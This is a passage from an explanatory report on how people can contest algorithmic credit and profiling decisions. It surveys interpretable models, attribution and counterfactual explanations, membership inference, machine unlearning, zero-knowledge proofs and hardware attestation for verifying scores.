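Companies could avoid some of these difficulties by using models that people can read. The Catalan study is good evidence against the usual objection that simple models predict less well. Singh and Castillo built a scoring system that gives whole-number points for up to 43 characteristics, so an inmate could recalculate his score by hand. They compared it with boosted trees, which combine many decision trees and are much harder to follow. An outside audit had recommended boosted trees as a replacement for RisCanvi. Balanced accuracy, the average of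 the shares of reoffenders and of non-reoffenders that a model classifies correctly, was 70.0% for the scoring system and 70.7% for the boosted trees.

This result comes from a table of characteristics that prison staff had already assessed. SCHUFA, by contrast, says that simplifying its score made it somewhat less accurate. With free text, the loss of accuracy can be large. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, a conventional model that used preset features of the chats scored 0.52 for country, compared with the language model's 0.86. For age, the scores were close, at 0.48 and 0.51. A lender with a dozen facts about each applicant therefore has less justification for using an unreadable model than a company that analyses conversations.

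The choice between equally good models is arbitrary even when the models are readable. The 78 models that disagreed about roughly 30% of inmates were all simple scoring systems. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each inmate the lowest of the 78 scores, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with a single simple model, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly classed as risks from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. A lender that followed the same rule would accept any applicant accepted by at least one of its models, and would have to pay for the additional defaults.

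## Experiments on explanations and on tests of data use

A company that keeps a complex model can still try to explain individual results, commonly in one of two ways. Feature attributions show how much each piece of the person's data contributed to the result, as in "the default lowered your score by 150 points". Counterfactual explanations, which the CJEU thought might be sufficient in CK's case, state what would have had to be different for the result to change. Software can produce both without revealing the model.

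### How software divides a score among its causes

The best-known attributions are Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a group's winnings among its members. To compute them, software starts with a reference person's data, replaces that person's features with the applicant's, one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. The order can matter, so the software averages each feature's effect over all possible orders.

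In a more complicated version of the invented lender's formula, a default subtracts 150 points, but only 50 if the person's oldest account is over ten years old. The applicant with a stranger's debt in her file has 3 years at her address, a 4-year-old account and one default, so she scores 460. The reference person has 6 years at the address, a 12-year-old account and no default, and scores 500 + 60 + 240 = 800. The software has to explain the gap of 340 points.

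The address accounts for 30 points in any order. The other two features interact:

| Order of the changes | Account | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Account first, then default | −160 | −150 |
| Default first, then account | −260 | −50 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −210 | −100 |

In the second row, the younger account subtracts 160 points directly and another 100 because the default now counts in full. The three Shapley values, −30, −210 and −100, add up to −340.

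The applicant would therefore learn that her young account was the main problem, although the false default is what lost her the loan. If the reference person's account is 9 years old instead of 12, the values are −30 for the address, −100 for the account and −150 for the default, so the default ranks first. Both calculations are correct. The first gives the default a value of −100, but correcting the default would gain her 150 points in either case.

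Someone who knows the published formula can use an attribution to detect a wrong weight. If the software awards 5 points per address year instead of 10, the attribution shows that the three-year gap lowers her score by 15 points, and she can work out that it should be 30. Without the formula, 15 would seem as plausible to her as 30.

Twelve features give 4,096 combinations, so software usually avoids evaluating them all. SHAP, a popular package for Shapley values, includes a fast method for decision trees (TreeSHAP) and an approximate one for any model (KernelSHAP). The main alternative, LIME, generates artificial records similar to the applicant's, runs them through the model and fits a weighted sum to the results, with the weights serving as the explanation.

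### How software finds a counterfactual

To produce a counterfactual, an algorithm searches for a version of the person's data that changes the result but stays as similar as possible to the original. Under the lender's original formula, the applicant could get from 460 to at least 600 with no default, with an account seven years older, or with 14 more years at her address. Somebody has to define "similar", because there is no purely mathematical way to decide whether removing one default is a bigger change than making the account seven years older.

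What an explanation reveals also depends on its purpose. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which is advice on getting a better decision next time, from contestability, which requires information that justifies demanding that the company revoke this decision. Developers who want to give useful advice restrict the search to changes people can make. Nobody can undo a past default, so a program restricted this way would never mention the default to our applicant. The restriction makes sense for someone who really defaulted, but it would hide the lender's mistake from her.

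Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. They still see advantages in counterfactuals, which take few resources to produce and are easy for laypeople to understand.

### Do the methods agree?

Attribution methods often contradict each other. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the study that defined this "disagreement problem" compared six methods and found median rank correlations below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank features in the same order of importance, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

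Newer work on credit data shows the same pattern. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, but the rank correlation among those eight was only 0.43. Home ownership ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. In *XALIGN* (2026), TreeSHAP and LIME both showed an effect of age for young applicants and an opposite effect for several older groups. KernelSHAP showed a similar effect for the youngest applicants but almost none for the other groups. The three methods' results were much closer for the length and size of the loan.

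*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that many such comparisons are unfair because the methods calculate different quantities and shouldn't be expected to agree, as the two reference people above illustrate. This defends the methods' mathematics, but it doesn't help the applicant, who receives one list of reasons from a lender that chose both the method and the reference. A lender that wanted to avoid giving an awkward reason could try several methods and send her the most convenient list.

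An explanation also depends on which of several equally good models the company picked. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that gave the same person the same prediction, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of these pairs, the three most important features differed in at least one place, and 8% of pairs had none in common. In census data, sex could be among the top three for one model and not for the other. An inspector looking for sex discrimination would then have a lead only if the company had picked the first model, even though both models gave the person the same result.

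TreeSHAP gave identical values when the researchers ran it ten times on the same input, so the disagreement came from differences in how the models used the data, not from noise in the explanations. LIME's explanations vary more between runs because it generates its invented people at random. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME in its tests.

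### What attributions cannot do

Some of these problems have no technical solution. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are strongly correlated. The software Lean has checked the proof.

Suppose everyone opens their first account in the year they move to their current address, so that the number of years is always the same for both. A model that gives 10 points per address year and 20 per account year then gives everyone the same score as a model with these weights reversed. The lender may switch from one model to the other just by retraining. A faithful ranking of the two features has to put the account first for one model and the address first for the other, so it can't also be stable. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the features unranked, and a lender's letter could do this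 honestly by naming them together.

People most want to use an attribution to predict the effect of a change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that two flexible models can give a person the same attribution even though raising a feature would help her under one model and harm her under the other. Anyone who has only the attribution can do no better than guess which effect the change would have. This result applies to complete and linear methods, which include Shapley values. It is less of a worry for a simple points table like SCHUFA's, where the direction of each effect is obvious.

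Explainability research has given little attention to what an explanation should achieve. *Position* (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined any goal an explanation should meet.

These results assume that the company is honest, but companies can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

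### What a surprising explanation proves

People usually judge an explanation by common sense. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan of €10,000, and LIME indicates that asking for more money would have improved her chances. That looks like an error in the model and may well be one, but Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that it does not show that the decision about her was wrong. The model may score people who ask for €12,000 too highly and still score her correctly.

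They reach similar conclusions about two other methods, counterfactuals and anchors. A counterfactual may show that the bank accepts someone almost identical to her, but the mistake could be accepting that person rather than refusing her. An anchor is a condition that nearly always fixes the result for similar people. For her refusal, it might be "less than two years in the job". If she can show that this is a bad reason, she has again found only an error somewhere near her case, and most models make errors somewhere.

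This standard is demanding because meeting it requires showing something that would oblige the bank to reverse its decision. Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, a person does not have to prove anything to ask for a human to review her case. An odd explanation is a good reason to ask, and the reviewer can use it to decide what to check.

Freiesleben and his co-authors name three kinds of evidence that they think should lead a bank, by its own standards, to change its decision. Two of these are important information that the model ignored and disagreement among equally good models. If 60 of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 40 accept her, either the 60 or the 40 misjudge what her data justifies, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of getting her case wrong. The bank can reply that this is the risk before it picks a model, and that it doesn't show the 60 are wrong.

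The remaining kind of challenge, that an input was false, is the most practical. If the person can prove the error, and the model would have accepted her with the correct input, the decision should be overturned. To find out whether the model would have accepted her, she needs to be able to run it on data she chooses. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend allowing each person a limited number of such tests, as do Huang and Grote.

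Two tests would be enough for our applicant to check both of the original faults. If she enters "no default" and her score rises by 150 points, she knows that the lender has a default on record for her. If she adds a year at her address and the score rises by 5 points instead of 10, she knows that the software departs from the published formula. A few tests like these can tell a person a lot about her own case but reveal little about a complex model, which weakens the objection lenders will raise, that people could reconstruct the model this way. Unless the lender can prove that the test page runs the same model that refused her, she would have to trust that it does.

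### Do explanations help people notice mistakes?

Even a correct explanation is useful only if people act on it. The obvious experiment is to show people both right and wrong decisions, explain only some of the decisions, and count the errors people catch. Recent studies come close to this, but they leave largely open whether explanations help people catch errors.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 participants made parole decisions with an AI system's recommendations. Explanations described the system's bias as low or high, and the participants' decisions became fairer. But the researchers produced the bias figures with a random number generator, so the experiment tests how people respond to a warning, not whether explanation software would correctly identify which systems are biased.

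*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) gave 35 personnel specialists and 35 job seekers a tool for assessing the fairness of hiring software. Participants did not always notice the bias, even with the tool, a nine-minute tutorial and over an hour spent on the study. A rejected applicant gets far less help with a letter.

Other experiments measure whether people like or understand an explanation. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactuals that give a range of values and reports benefits for understanding and trust among its 236 participants, nearly all of whom had a university degree. More trust is an advantage only if the decision was right, since someone refused by mistake would be better off doubting it.

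People may also not read the explanations they get. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 283 people performed a task with AI advice. Of these, 72 got the advice without an explanation, and the others got it with highlighted data, a text or a bar chart. Half of the final decisions took less than six seconds. The researchers asked whether participants had usually read the explanations, and considered whether online panels might be unsuitable for such studies. Someone who has just lost a flat has a stronger motive to read carefully, so the experiment may underestimate how carefully she would read an explanation.

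Explanations are not much more useful to lawyers, who would have to use them in a dispute. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal scholars examined technical explanations of credit decisions and found them lacking in clarity, content and usefulness for exercising legal rights, although some were optimistic about the methods. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, reports that lawyers in earlier studies found such output alien because they are used to facts and arguments rather than passages that software has marked as relevant.

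Górski examines the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026. It gives consumers a right to a clear explanation whenever automated processing is "involved" in a credit assessment, so they need not show that software alone made the decision. He fears a "regulatory fiction" in which banks meet this duty with technical details that nobody can use. He points out that we don't ask judges to describe their brain activity when they explain a decision. He would rather have banks justify a refusal as judges do, with the facts, the rules and an argument that connects them.

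His proposal would give people reasons they could use to contest a bank's judgement. However, a bank could write a persuasive justification for a score that its software miscalculated, and the more persuasive the justification, the less likely anyone would be to check the calculation. To find out whether the stated reasons are the real ones, an applicant also needs the inputs and a way to test the model.

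### Was a person's data used to train the model?

Explanations concern the data about a person that a model uses to score her. The model may also have been trained on her data, perhaps without a legal basis or against her objection, and she would then want to show that it was.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced a test of whether a record was in a model's training data. Models tend to fit the records they were trained on a little better than new ones, so the tester runs a record through the model and checks how well the model fits it. A language model, for instance, assigns a probability to each successive word of a text. If the probabilities are unusually high, the tester concludes that the text was probably in the training data.

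A text can be unusually easy for a model to predict because the model was trained on it, or because it is a standard letter that anyone could have written. To use the test as evidence, the tester has to know its false-positive rate, which is how often it gives a positive result when a company has not used the text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that outsiders cannot establish this rate for a large commercial model, because they would have to retrain the model many times without the text and have neither the training data nor the money to do so.

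The simplest substitute testers have tried is to compare the text with texts the model cannot have been trained on, such as articles published after its training ended. But newer articles mention newer events, so they would score as less familiar even if the model had been trained on neither group. Articles from just before and just after the cut-off date are more alike, but the company may have collected that source a year earlier, in which case neither group was in the training data.

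Another substitute is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. Even a model that was not trained on the books would assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because there are many reviews and fan pages about him online.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag records that merely resemble one in the training data, and warned that a company could use these errors to discredit an auditor in court. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) likewise concludes that a positive result does not prove an individual's claim that their data was used.

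### One document or a dozen

Researchers who control a model's training can measure things that outsiders cannot. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last part of the main training of OLMo 2 1B, a small language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its data and methods. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to add to the training data. For comparison, they used the institute's own version of the model, which was trained on the same data without the added documents. Zhang and colleagues had said that such a comparison was missing.

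Even with this ideal comparison, the basic test recognised only 3.8% of the previously unseen documents that the researchers had inserted once, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Refinements raised the share recognised to 31.4%. Suppose a company used 100 of 10,000 documents. The basic test would correctly flag about four documents and wrongly flag about 99, so nearly every accusation would be false.

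The experiment also shows why comparisons can easily mislead. Even scientific papers that the researchers had not inserted became more familiar to the model, because it had trained on similar papers. This effect was almost twice as large as the additional effect of inserting a particular paper.

Groups of documents are much easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs, a test at the usual 5% significance level had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. For the same chance, the test needed 14 pairs when the comparison model was trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 pairs when it was an earlier published version of the model. Repetition also helped, and the test detected most papers at a false-positive rate of 1% once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times.

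A blogger with a hundred posts therefore has a better chance of showing that a company used her data than a patient with one record does, provided the blogger also has similar texts that the company certainly did not use. These figures come from one small model, and the tester needs the model's exact word probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

### Evidence that Zhang and colleagues accept

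Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof that a model was trained on a text. For the first, the text's owner picks one random string out of, say, 1,000 and hides it in the page before publishing it. Later she ranks all 1,000 by the probability the model assigns them. If the model was not trained on her page, her string is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking, so it has at most a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. She knows this false-positive rate without retraining the model, because she chose the string at random. The string must be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere.

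*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) develops this idea with less conspicuous markers. In 36,000 simulated trials, the test ranked a used document above an unused one about 89% of the time, but it has not yet done so on real models.

Owners can also watermark a text by favouring certain words in a secret pattern, which a model trained on the text picks up. The watermark can be detected even if only 5% of the training text carries it, a share that is easy for a large publisher to supply but impossible for a private person. The last kind of proof needs no preparation by the owner. If a short prompt makes the model reproduce a long, distinctive passage word for word, the match can't plausibly be a coincidence.

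These methods suit authors better than bank customers. A customer cannot insert a random string into her repayment history, and a credit model produces scores rather than passages of text. For most of the inferences discussed so far, people would have to rely on the company's records or an authority's inspection to find out which data was used.

### Confirming that data has gone

If a person has her data erased, the company can delete her record from its database but keep the model it trained on that record. Machine unlearning means removing the record's influence from the model as well, ideally without retraining it from scratch.

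She cannot confirm this by looking at the finished model. A very simple model might predict repayment from the share of past customers who repaid, say 95 out of 100. If the company replaces her record with that of another customer who also repaid, the model still gives 95%, just as it would if the company had done nothing. Real models contain far more numbers, but different training data can still lead to the same model.

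Testing a model's behaviour does little to verify that it has unlearned a person's data. According to *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024), a model may perform just as well on a person's record after unlearning it, so its accuracy is little evidence either way. A membership test that finds no trace of the record is also weak evidence of deletion. The basic test in the OLMo experiment missed 96% of the documents known to be in the training data, so it would have wrongly indicated that nearly all of them had been deleted. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows more generally that a model's answers alone cannot establish that the model has changed internally.

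Specialists who can inspect the inside of a model before and after the change can do better, but a customer has no such access. *Machine Unlearning* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that the available checks seldom give strong proof and are too difficult for ordinary users. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) proposes checking the procedure instead of the result. The company would have to prove which dataset it trained the model on, that it carried out the unlearning correctly, and that the person's record is not in the new dataset.

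## Proofs and protected hardware that show a computation was done as stated

The cryptographic proofs that a company would need for verifiable unlearning also work for scores. A lender can use them to show an applicant that it applied one particular formula to her data, without revealing the formula.

### Proving a score of 610

Suppose the lender in the invented example no longer publishes its weights of 500, 10, 20 and −150, but instead publishes a commitment to them before it takes any applications. A commitment is a short value from which nobody can read the weights, but which prevents the lender from changing them later without anyone noticing.

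One common method uses two public numbers, g and h. For each weight b, the lender picks a secret random number r and publishes

C = g^b × h^r

keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime number. Without the random number, anyone could try 1, 2, 3 and so on until one of them matched the published value.

The applicant has lived at her address for 3 years and has a 4-year-old account and no default. The lender computes her score of 610 and sends it to her with the data it used and one more number, R = r₀ + 3r₁ + 4r₂. An app on her phone then combines the published commitments in the same way as the formula combines the weights:

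C₀ × C₁^3 × C₂^4 = g^(b₀ + 3b₁ + 4b₂) × h^(r₀ + 3r₁ + 4r₂)

This works because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. The app can check whether the left-hand side equals g^610 × h^R without knowing any of the weights. If the two sides are equal, the committed weights and her data give 610.

Suppose the lender's software secretly awards 5 points per address year and gives her 595. The left-hand side still contains 610, because the lender put 10 into C₁. To make 595 pass, the lender would need a different R that makes up for the missing 15 points, which would require working out which power of h equals g^15. If g and h are suitable and the numbers are hundreds of digits long, no known method can do this in a realistic time on today's computers. The check therefore fails, and the applicant detects a fault she could not have found by reading her file.

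R does not reveal the weights, because it is compatible with every set of weights that would give her 610. With a full zero-knowledge proof, the lender can show that it knows a suitable R without disclosing it. More complicated models need more elaborate proofs, but these also show that the committed model produces this result from this data. An authority can run the same check as the applicant.

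The proof reveals nothing beyond what the scores already reveal, but three applicants who compare their exact scores can still work out two of the weights.

All applicants have to see the same commitment. Otherwise, the lender could use a second set of weights for people from a certain district and still produce a valid proof for each of their scores. The lender should publish the commitment somewhere it cannot quietly change it, such as a newspaper. Applicants can then compare one short value without revealing their finances to each other. The lender needs a new, dated commitment each time it retrains its model, so that an auditor can see which version was in force when.

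The applicant also cannot see which values the lender committed to. A lender that committed to 5 points from the start could prove that the score of 595 was computed correctly, even if its website promised 10. An authority has to open the commitment and compare it with what the website promised.

### From a visa lottery to credit scores

*Accountable Algorithms* (Joshua Kroll and colleagues, 2017) proposes using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs for automated decisions. Its main example is the lottery in which the US State Department gives 50,000 immigrants a year the chance of a permanent visa. The 2012 lottery at first produced wrong results because of programming errors, and some applicants suspect the government of favouritism. Publishing the program would not show whether the draw was fair, because the program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system and nobody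 could repeat the draw. Applicants also do not want their data published.

Under the proposal, the department would publish a commitment to its program well before the draw, for example in the government's official journal. It would also publish a commitment to the applicants' data. A single starting number, the seed, would determine all the program's random choices, and outside organisations would help choose it. The department would then prove that this program, this data and this seed produce the announced winners. It could still add invented applicants, which *Accountable Algorithms* concedes is hard to rule out.

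The decision-maker commits to its policy, the input and the outcome, and proves that the policy produces that outcome from that input. If a case goes to court, the judge can order the decision-maker to open the commitments. The decision-maker cannot replace a discriminatory policy with a harmless one in the meantime. If it refuses to open the commitments, the judge can assume that their contents would count against it.

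If the company in the dispute about CK's credit rating had published a commitment before she applied for her phone contract, it could have proved her rating without showing her the 25 strangers' files that the court's expert wanted her to see. She would still have needed an explanation, because a proof that a secret formula gives a certain number doesn't show why the number is low.

### What a proof costs

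A phone can check a sum with four weights almost instantly, but proofs for larger models take far more computing resources. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), this is because proof software often calculates with whole numbers of about 256 bits, whereas AI processors use numbers of 8 or 16 bits, and because a proof has to account for every intermediate value. For one step of additional training on a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the software needed about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total and had to work through the model layer by layer.

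The company does nearly all of this work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, on a language model of that size. The proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. It was 183 kilobytes, which is smaller than most photographs.

Proving has become much faster. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) describes a system that proved a result from a tiny language model in 14 seconds on a laptop and verified it in half a second. The older tool ezkl needed 237 seconds for the same proof, plus more than 400 seconds of preparation. In the table, the figures for zkGPT, zkLLM and the company Attestable come from the overview by Xia and colleagues. The figure for FlashProve is calculated from the time per parameter and token (a word or part of a word) given in *Sable* (2026), a paper on a competing system.

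| System | Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jolt Atlas* | nanoGPT | 0.25 million | 14 s | laptop |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 124 million | 22 s | server without graphics processor |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 | 13 billion | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | one A100 graphics processor |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion, of which 16 billion per token | about 9 s for 1,024 tokens | one H100 graphics processor |
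| Attestable | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.02 s per token | one H100 graphics processor |

The systems differ in hardware, precision and what they prove, so the table is a poor basis for ranking them. It does show that model size alone no longer rules out a proof.

FlashProve, a prototype by the AI company Anthropic and several academics, is meant to let users check that an answer came from the model the developer names, since a service that passes on their questions could secretly substitute a cheaper one (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the extra computation at 70 to 95 times the normal amount. That is too much for every chatbot message, but if a language model has inferred something damaging about one person, it is reasonable to spend nine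 seconds on one processor to establish which model did it, provided the company had committed to its model and kept a record of the input.

Rounding is another difficulty. The invented score uses whole numbers, so the proof and the lender's software agree exactly. Language models use approximate decimals, but most proofs cover a copy of the model converted to whole numbers. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the outputs of the copy and the real model can diverge over a long text, so an honest company sometimes cannot prove its own answer.

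Song's system instead commits to the model that actually runs and checks randomly chosen parts of the computation, allowing for rounding errors. The mathematics is the same as for an auditor who samples credit files. If half of the computation is wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all miss it is 1 in 2^105, which stays negligible even if the company makes 2^64 attempts. However, at the standard setting, a company could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Lowering this limit to 10% takes more than six times as many samples. That may be enough to expose a company that uses a cheaper model for whole answers, but a single wrong weight in a credit score would probably go unnoticed.

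*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also gives up certainty for speed, by checking a sample of the values inside the model. It takes about 6 milliseconds to commit to the whole computation and 12 to verify the proof. *NanoZK* (2026) keeps the proof complete but splits it into separate proofs for each layer, which many machines can produce at the same time.

A credit model with a few hundred weights is much smaller than anything in the table, so lenders cannot plausibly object that proofs would take too much computing time.

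### Proofs of explanations and fairness

A proof can also stop a lender from trying several explanation methods and sending the applicant the most convenient result. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a lender commits to its model and to the settings of the explanation method LIME. LIME runs the model on randomly generated artificial applicants, so a lender could otherwise keep generating new ones until it liked the explanation. To prevent this, the lender and the real applicant each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together determine the artificial applicants. The lender then proves that it ran the committed model on them and calculated the explanation correctly.

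The researchers tested this on three public datasets, two of them about credit, with neural networks of fewer than 700 weights. Each proof took at most about 90 seconds to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was no larger than 13 kilobytes. Each explanation involved 300 artificial applicants, so proving a single score should take much less time. Rounding the weights to four decimal places reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

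ExpProof guarantees that the bank calculated the explanation as agreed, but not that the explanation is any good. Yadav and colleagues warn that a bank could train a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations.

Proofs could also make it safer to rely on test queries, in which an applicant tries out different data. If the refusal and every test result come with a proof for the same commitment, she can tell that the test page runs the same model that produced the refusal.

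A related system, *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), issues each applicant a certificate of fairness. It treats a model as fair towards an applicant if her result would stay the same for any value of a sensitive characteristic, such as sex, even if her other data changed slightly. The certificate states how large these other changes can be, and the proof shows that the bank worked this out from the committed model. On German credit data, where the sensitive characteristic was being a foreign worker, a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average to produce and was 43.5 kilobytes in size. The networks had at most eight neurons in a layer, and the method becomes impractical for very large ones. *FairZK* (2025) instead measures fairness from a model's weights and summary information about the applicants, and took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters.

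A certificate of this kind rules out a crude form of discrimination, but it is weaker evidence against discrimination through proxies. If a lender's formula penalises short account histories and most foreign workers have short ones, changing "foreign worker" to "no" without changing the account history may not affect the result.

### Proofs of training

A company that proves how it trained its model could show whether it used a particular person's data, which outsiders can hardly determine by testing. Proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving how it computed one result. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training takes far longer, often involves random choices, and builds each step on the one before.

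*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) divides the task in two. First, the company commits to its training data and proves step by step that training on this data produced the committed weights. Then anyone can propose a question about the data or the model, and the company answers with another proof. For example, a photographer could ask whether any training picture closely resembles hers. On a set of 1,020 flower pictures, such an audit cost $108 in computing time. Other audits cost between 42 cents and $8,456. The most expensive one cost that much because it required training a model twice.

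At the most precise setting, proving one training step on a single picture took 328 seconds. One pass through the flower pictures would take nearly four days on one machine, while checking a proof takes about ten milliseconds. The proof reveals the model's structure but not its weights. It also doesn't protect against a company that manipulates the data before committing to it. The method allows training to start from an existing public model, which may have been trained on the photographer's picture, and the audit doesn't cover that earlier training.

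For simpler needs such as credit scoring, *ZKBoost* (2026) proves that boosted trees, a common choice for data in tables, were trained as stated. It tested this on up to 40,000 records with 54 features each. For language models, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) has the company prove only that its finished model reaches a stated level of performance on data the auditor chose. The proof doesn't cover the training steps, so the auditor learns nothing about whose data went into the model. Xia and colleagues report that proving the main operations for one text of 512 tokens took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters.

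### Protected hardware

A company can get a similar assurance with much less computation by using special processors that run a program in a protected area, shielded from the rest of the computer and from the people who operate it. When the lender loads its scoring program there, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the program. It then uses a secret key that the manufacturer built in to sign a report containing the fingerprint and the result. This is called remote attestation.

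The applicant's app checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the program she expects. If the lender changes the 10 in the program to a 5, the fingerprint changes. But if the program reads its weights from a separate file that the fingerprint doesn't cover, the lender could change the weights without changing the fingerprint.

The messaging service Signal has used remote attestation since 2017. Phones use it to check the program that compares their owners' address books with the list of Signal users.

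Remote attestation slows a computation only slightly. Song reports a throughput loss of 2.9% to 15.4% on an H100, whereas generating a proof with FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as the normal computation. Attestation also works with the program as it normally runs, so approximate decimals cause no trouble.

Protected hardware requires the applicant to trust that the manufacturer has kept its keys safe, that the processor's built-in software has no serious faults, and that nobody can spy on or interfere with the protected area from outside. With a zero-knowledge proof, she relies on mathematical assumptions instead, and the lender can use any kind of computer. Song adds that hardware attestation ties a service to certain processors and doesn't extend to Google's and Amazon's own AI chips.

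She also has to trust whoever inspected the program. A fingerprint is meaningless to her until someone has read the source code, confirmed that it produces the program with that fingerprint, and published the finding. A lender will not want to publish its scoring code, so an authority or an auditor bound to secrecy would have to inspect it. That amount of trust seems acceptable for a credit score, because a lender could cheat only with help from the chip maker or the inspector, or by exploiting a flaw in the hardware.

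### What a valid proof leaves open

Neither method shows that the input is true. The lender can prove the score of 460 for the applicant with a stranger's debt in her file, because 500 + 30 + 80 − 150 is 460. The proof still helps her a little, because it forces the lender to tell her which data it used. Without the proof, the lender could show her a file that omits the debt and compute her score from one that includes it.

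One reply is that the organisations that supply the data should sign it. Her bank could digitally sign the date she opened her account, and the proof could include a check of that signature. The lender could then no longer invent or alter the entry. But a creditor who has confused two people will also sign the wrong debt. She could then tell who had made the mistake, though she would still have to get it corrected. Knowing the source would have helped the man in Lower Saxony who could not trace the date SCHUFA held for his address.

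The methods also do not show that the model is sound. A lender could prove that it computed every score as stated, even if its formula predicts repayment badly. To address this, an authority or an independent auditor can test the committed model on real repayment records and sign the commitment if they approve the model. Each applicant then receives a proof that her score came from the approved model. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, find that such approval is reliable only if it rests on fresh test data that the company has not seen.

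Showing that the model in use is the one the authority approved is valuable in itself. *Accountable Algorithms* notes that many American voting districts have replaced certified voting software with updated versions that nobody had certified. With a commitment, voters could have noticed the switch. The authority still has to test the model, though, and proofs ease its shortage of engineers only by sparing it from testing the same model again for every complaint.

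Lawfulness is harder to put into a proof. A lender can prove that its model does not use nationality, or that changing an applicant's sex would not change her score, but it cannot prove in this way that it had a legal basis for buying her address history. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, objected to Kroll and colleagues' proposal in *Accountable Algorithms*, arguing that technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, since *Accountable Algorithms* accepts that policymakers have to decide what counts as discrimination and that someone should also investigate fairness afterwards. But Kim's warning applies to any company that presents a valid proof as evidence that it treats people fairly.

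Finally, the lender may prove a score of 610 and then ignore it. A bank employee could refuse the applicant because of an older score from another agency, and the proof would still be valid. The lender can partly address this by also committing to the decision and proving that it followed from the rule "accept applicants with at least 600 points". If the applicant then gets a refusal without a valid proof, she knows that something other than the rule decided her case. The reason might be legitimate, such as an income too low for the loan, but the lender would have to name it.

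None of these works reports that a credit agency, a public body or a data protection authority has used such proofs for real decisions. The visa lottery is only a proposal, and the credit experiments used public research data. Lenders have little legal reason to adopt such proofs, because the CJEU requires a truthful explanation and, where a company claims secrecy, a closed review, but no proof that the explanation is true. People don't need a proof for SCHUFA's new score, since they can recalculate it from the published points. A sensible first use would be SCHUFA's mortgage score, whose weights are secret.

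## Checking data use against a person's privacy preferences

A lender can prove that an applicant's credit score is correct and still use it for marketing after she has objected to that use. A computer could detect this if it had her objection in machine-readable form, a record of how the lender used the score, and a procedure for comparing the two.

### Writing a preference down

*Analysis of Privacy Policies to Enhance Informed Consent (Extended Version)* (Pardo and Le Métayer, 2019) presents PILOT, a language for expressing a person's privacy preferences. A PILOT policy specifies a type of data, who may collect it and under what condition, the permitted purposes, the date by which the collector must delete it, and any other organisations that may receive it.

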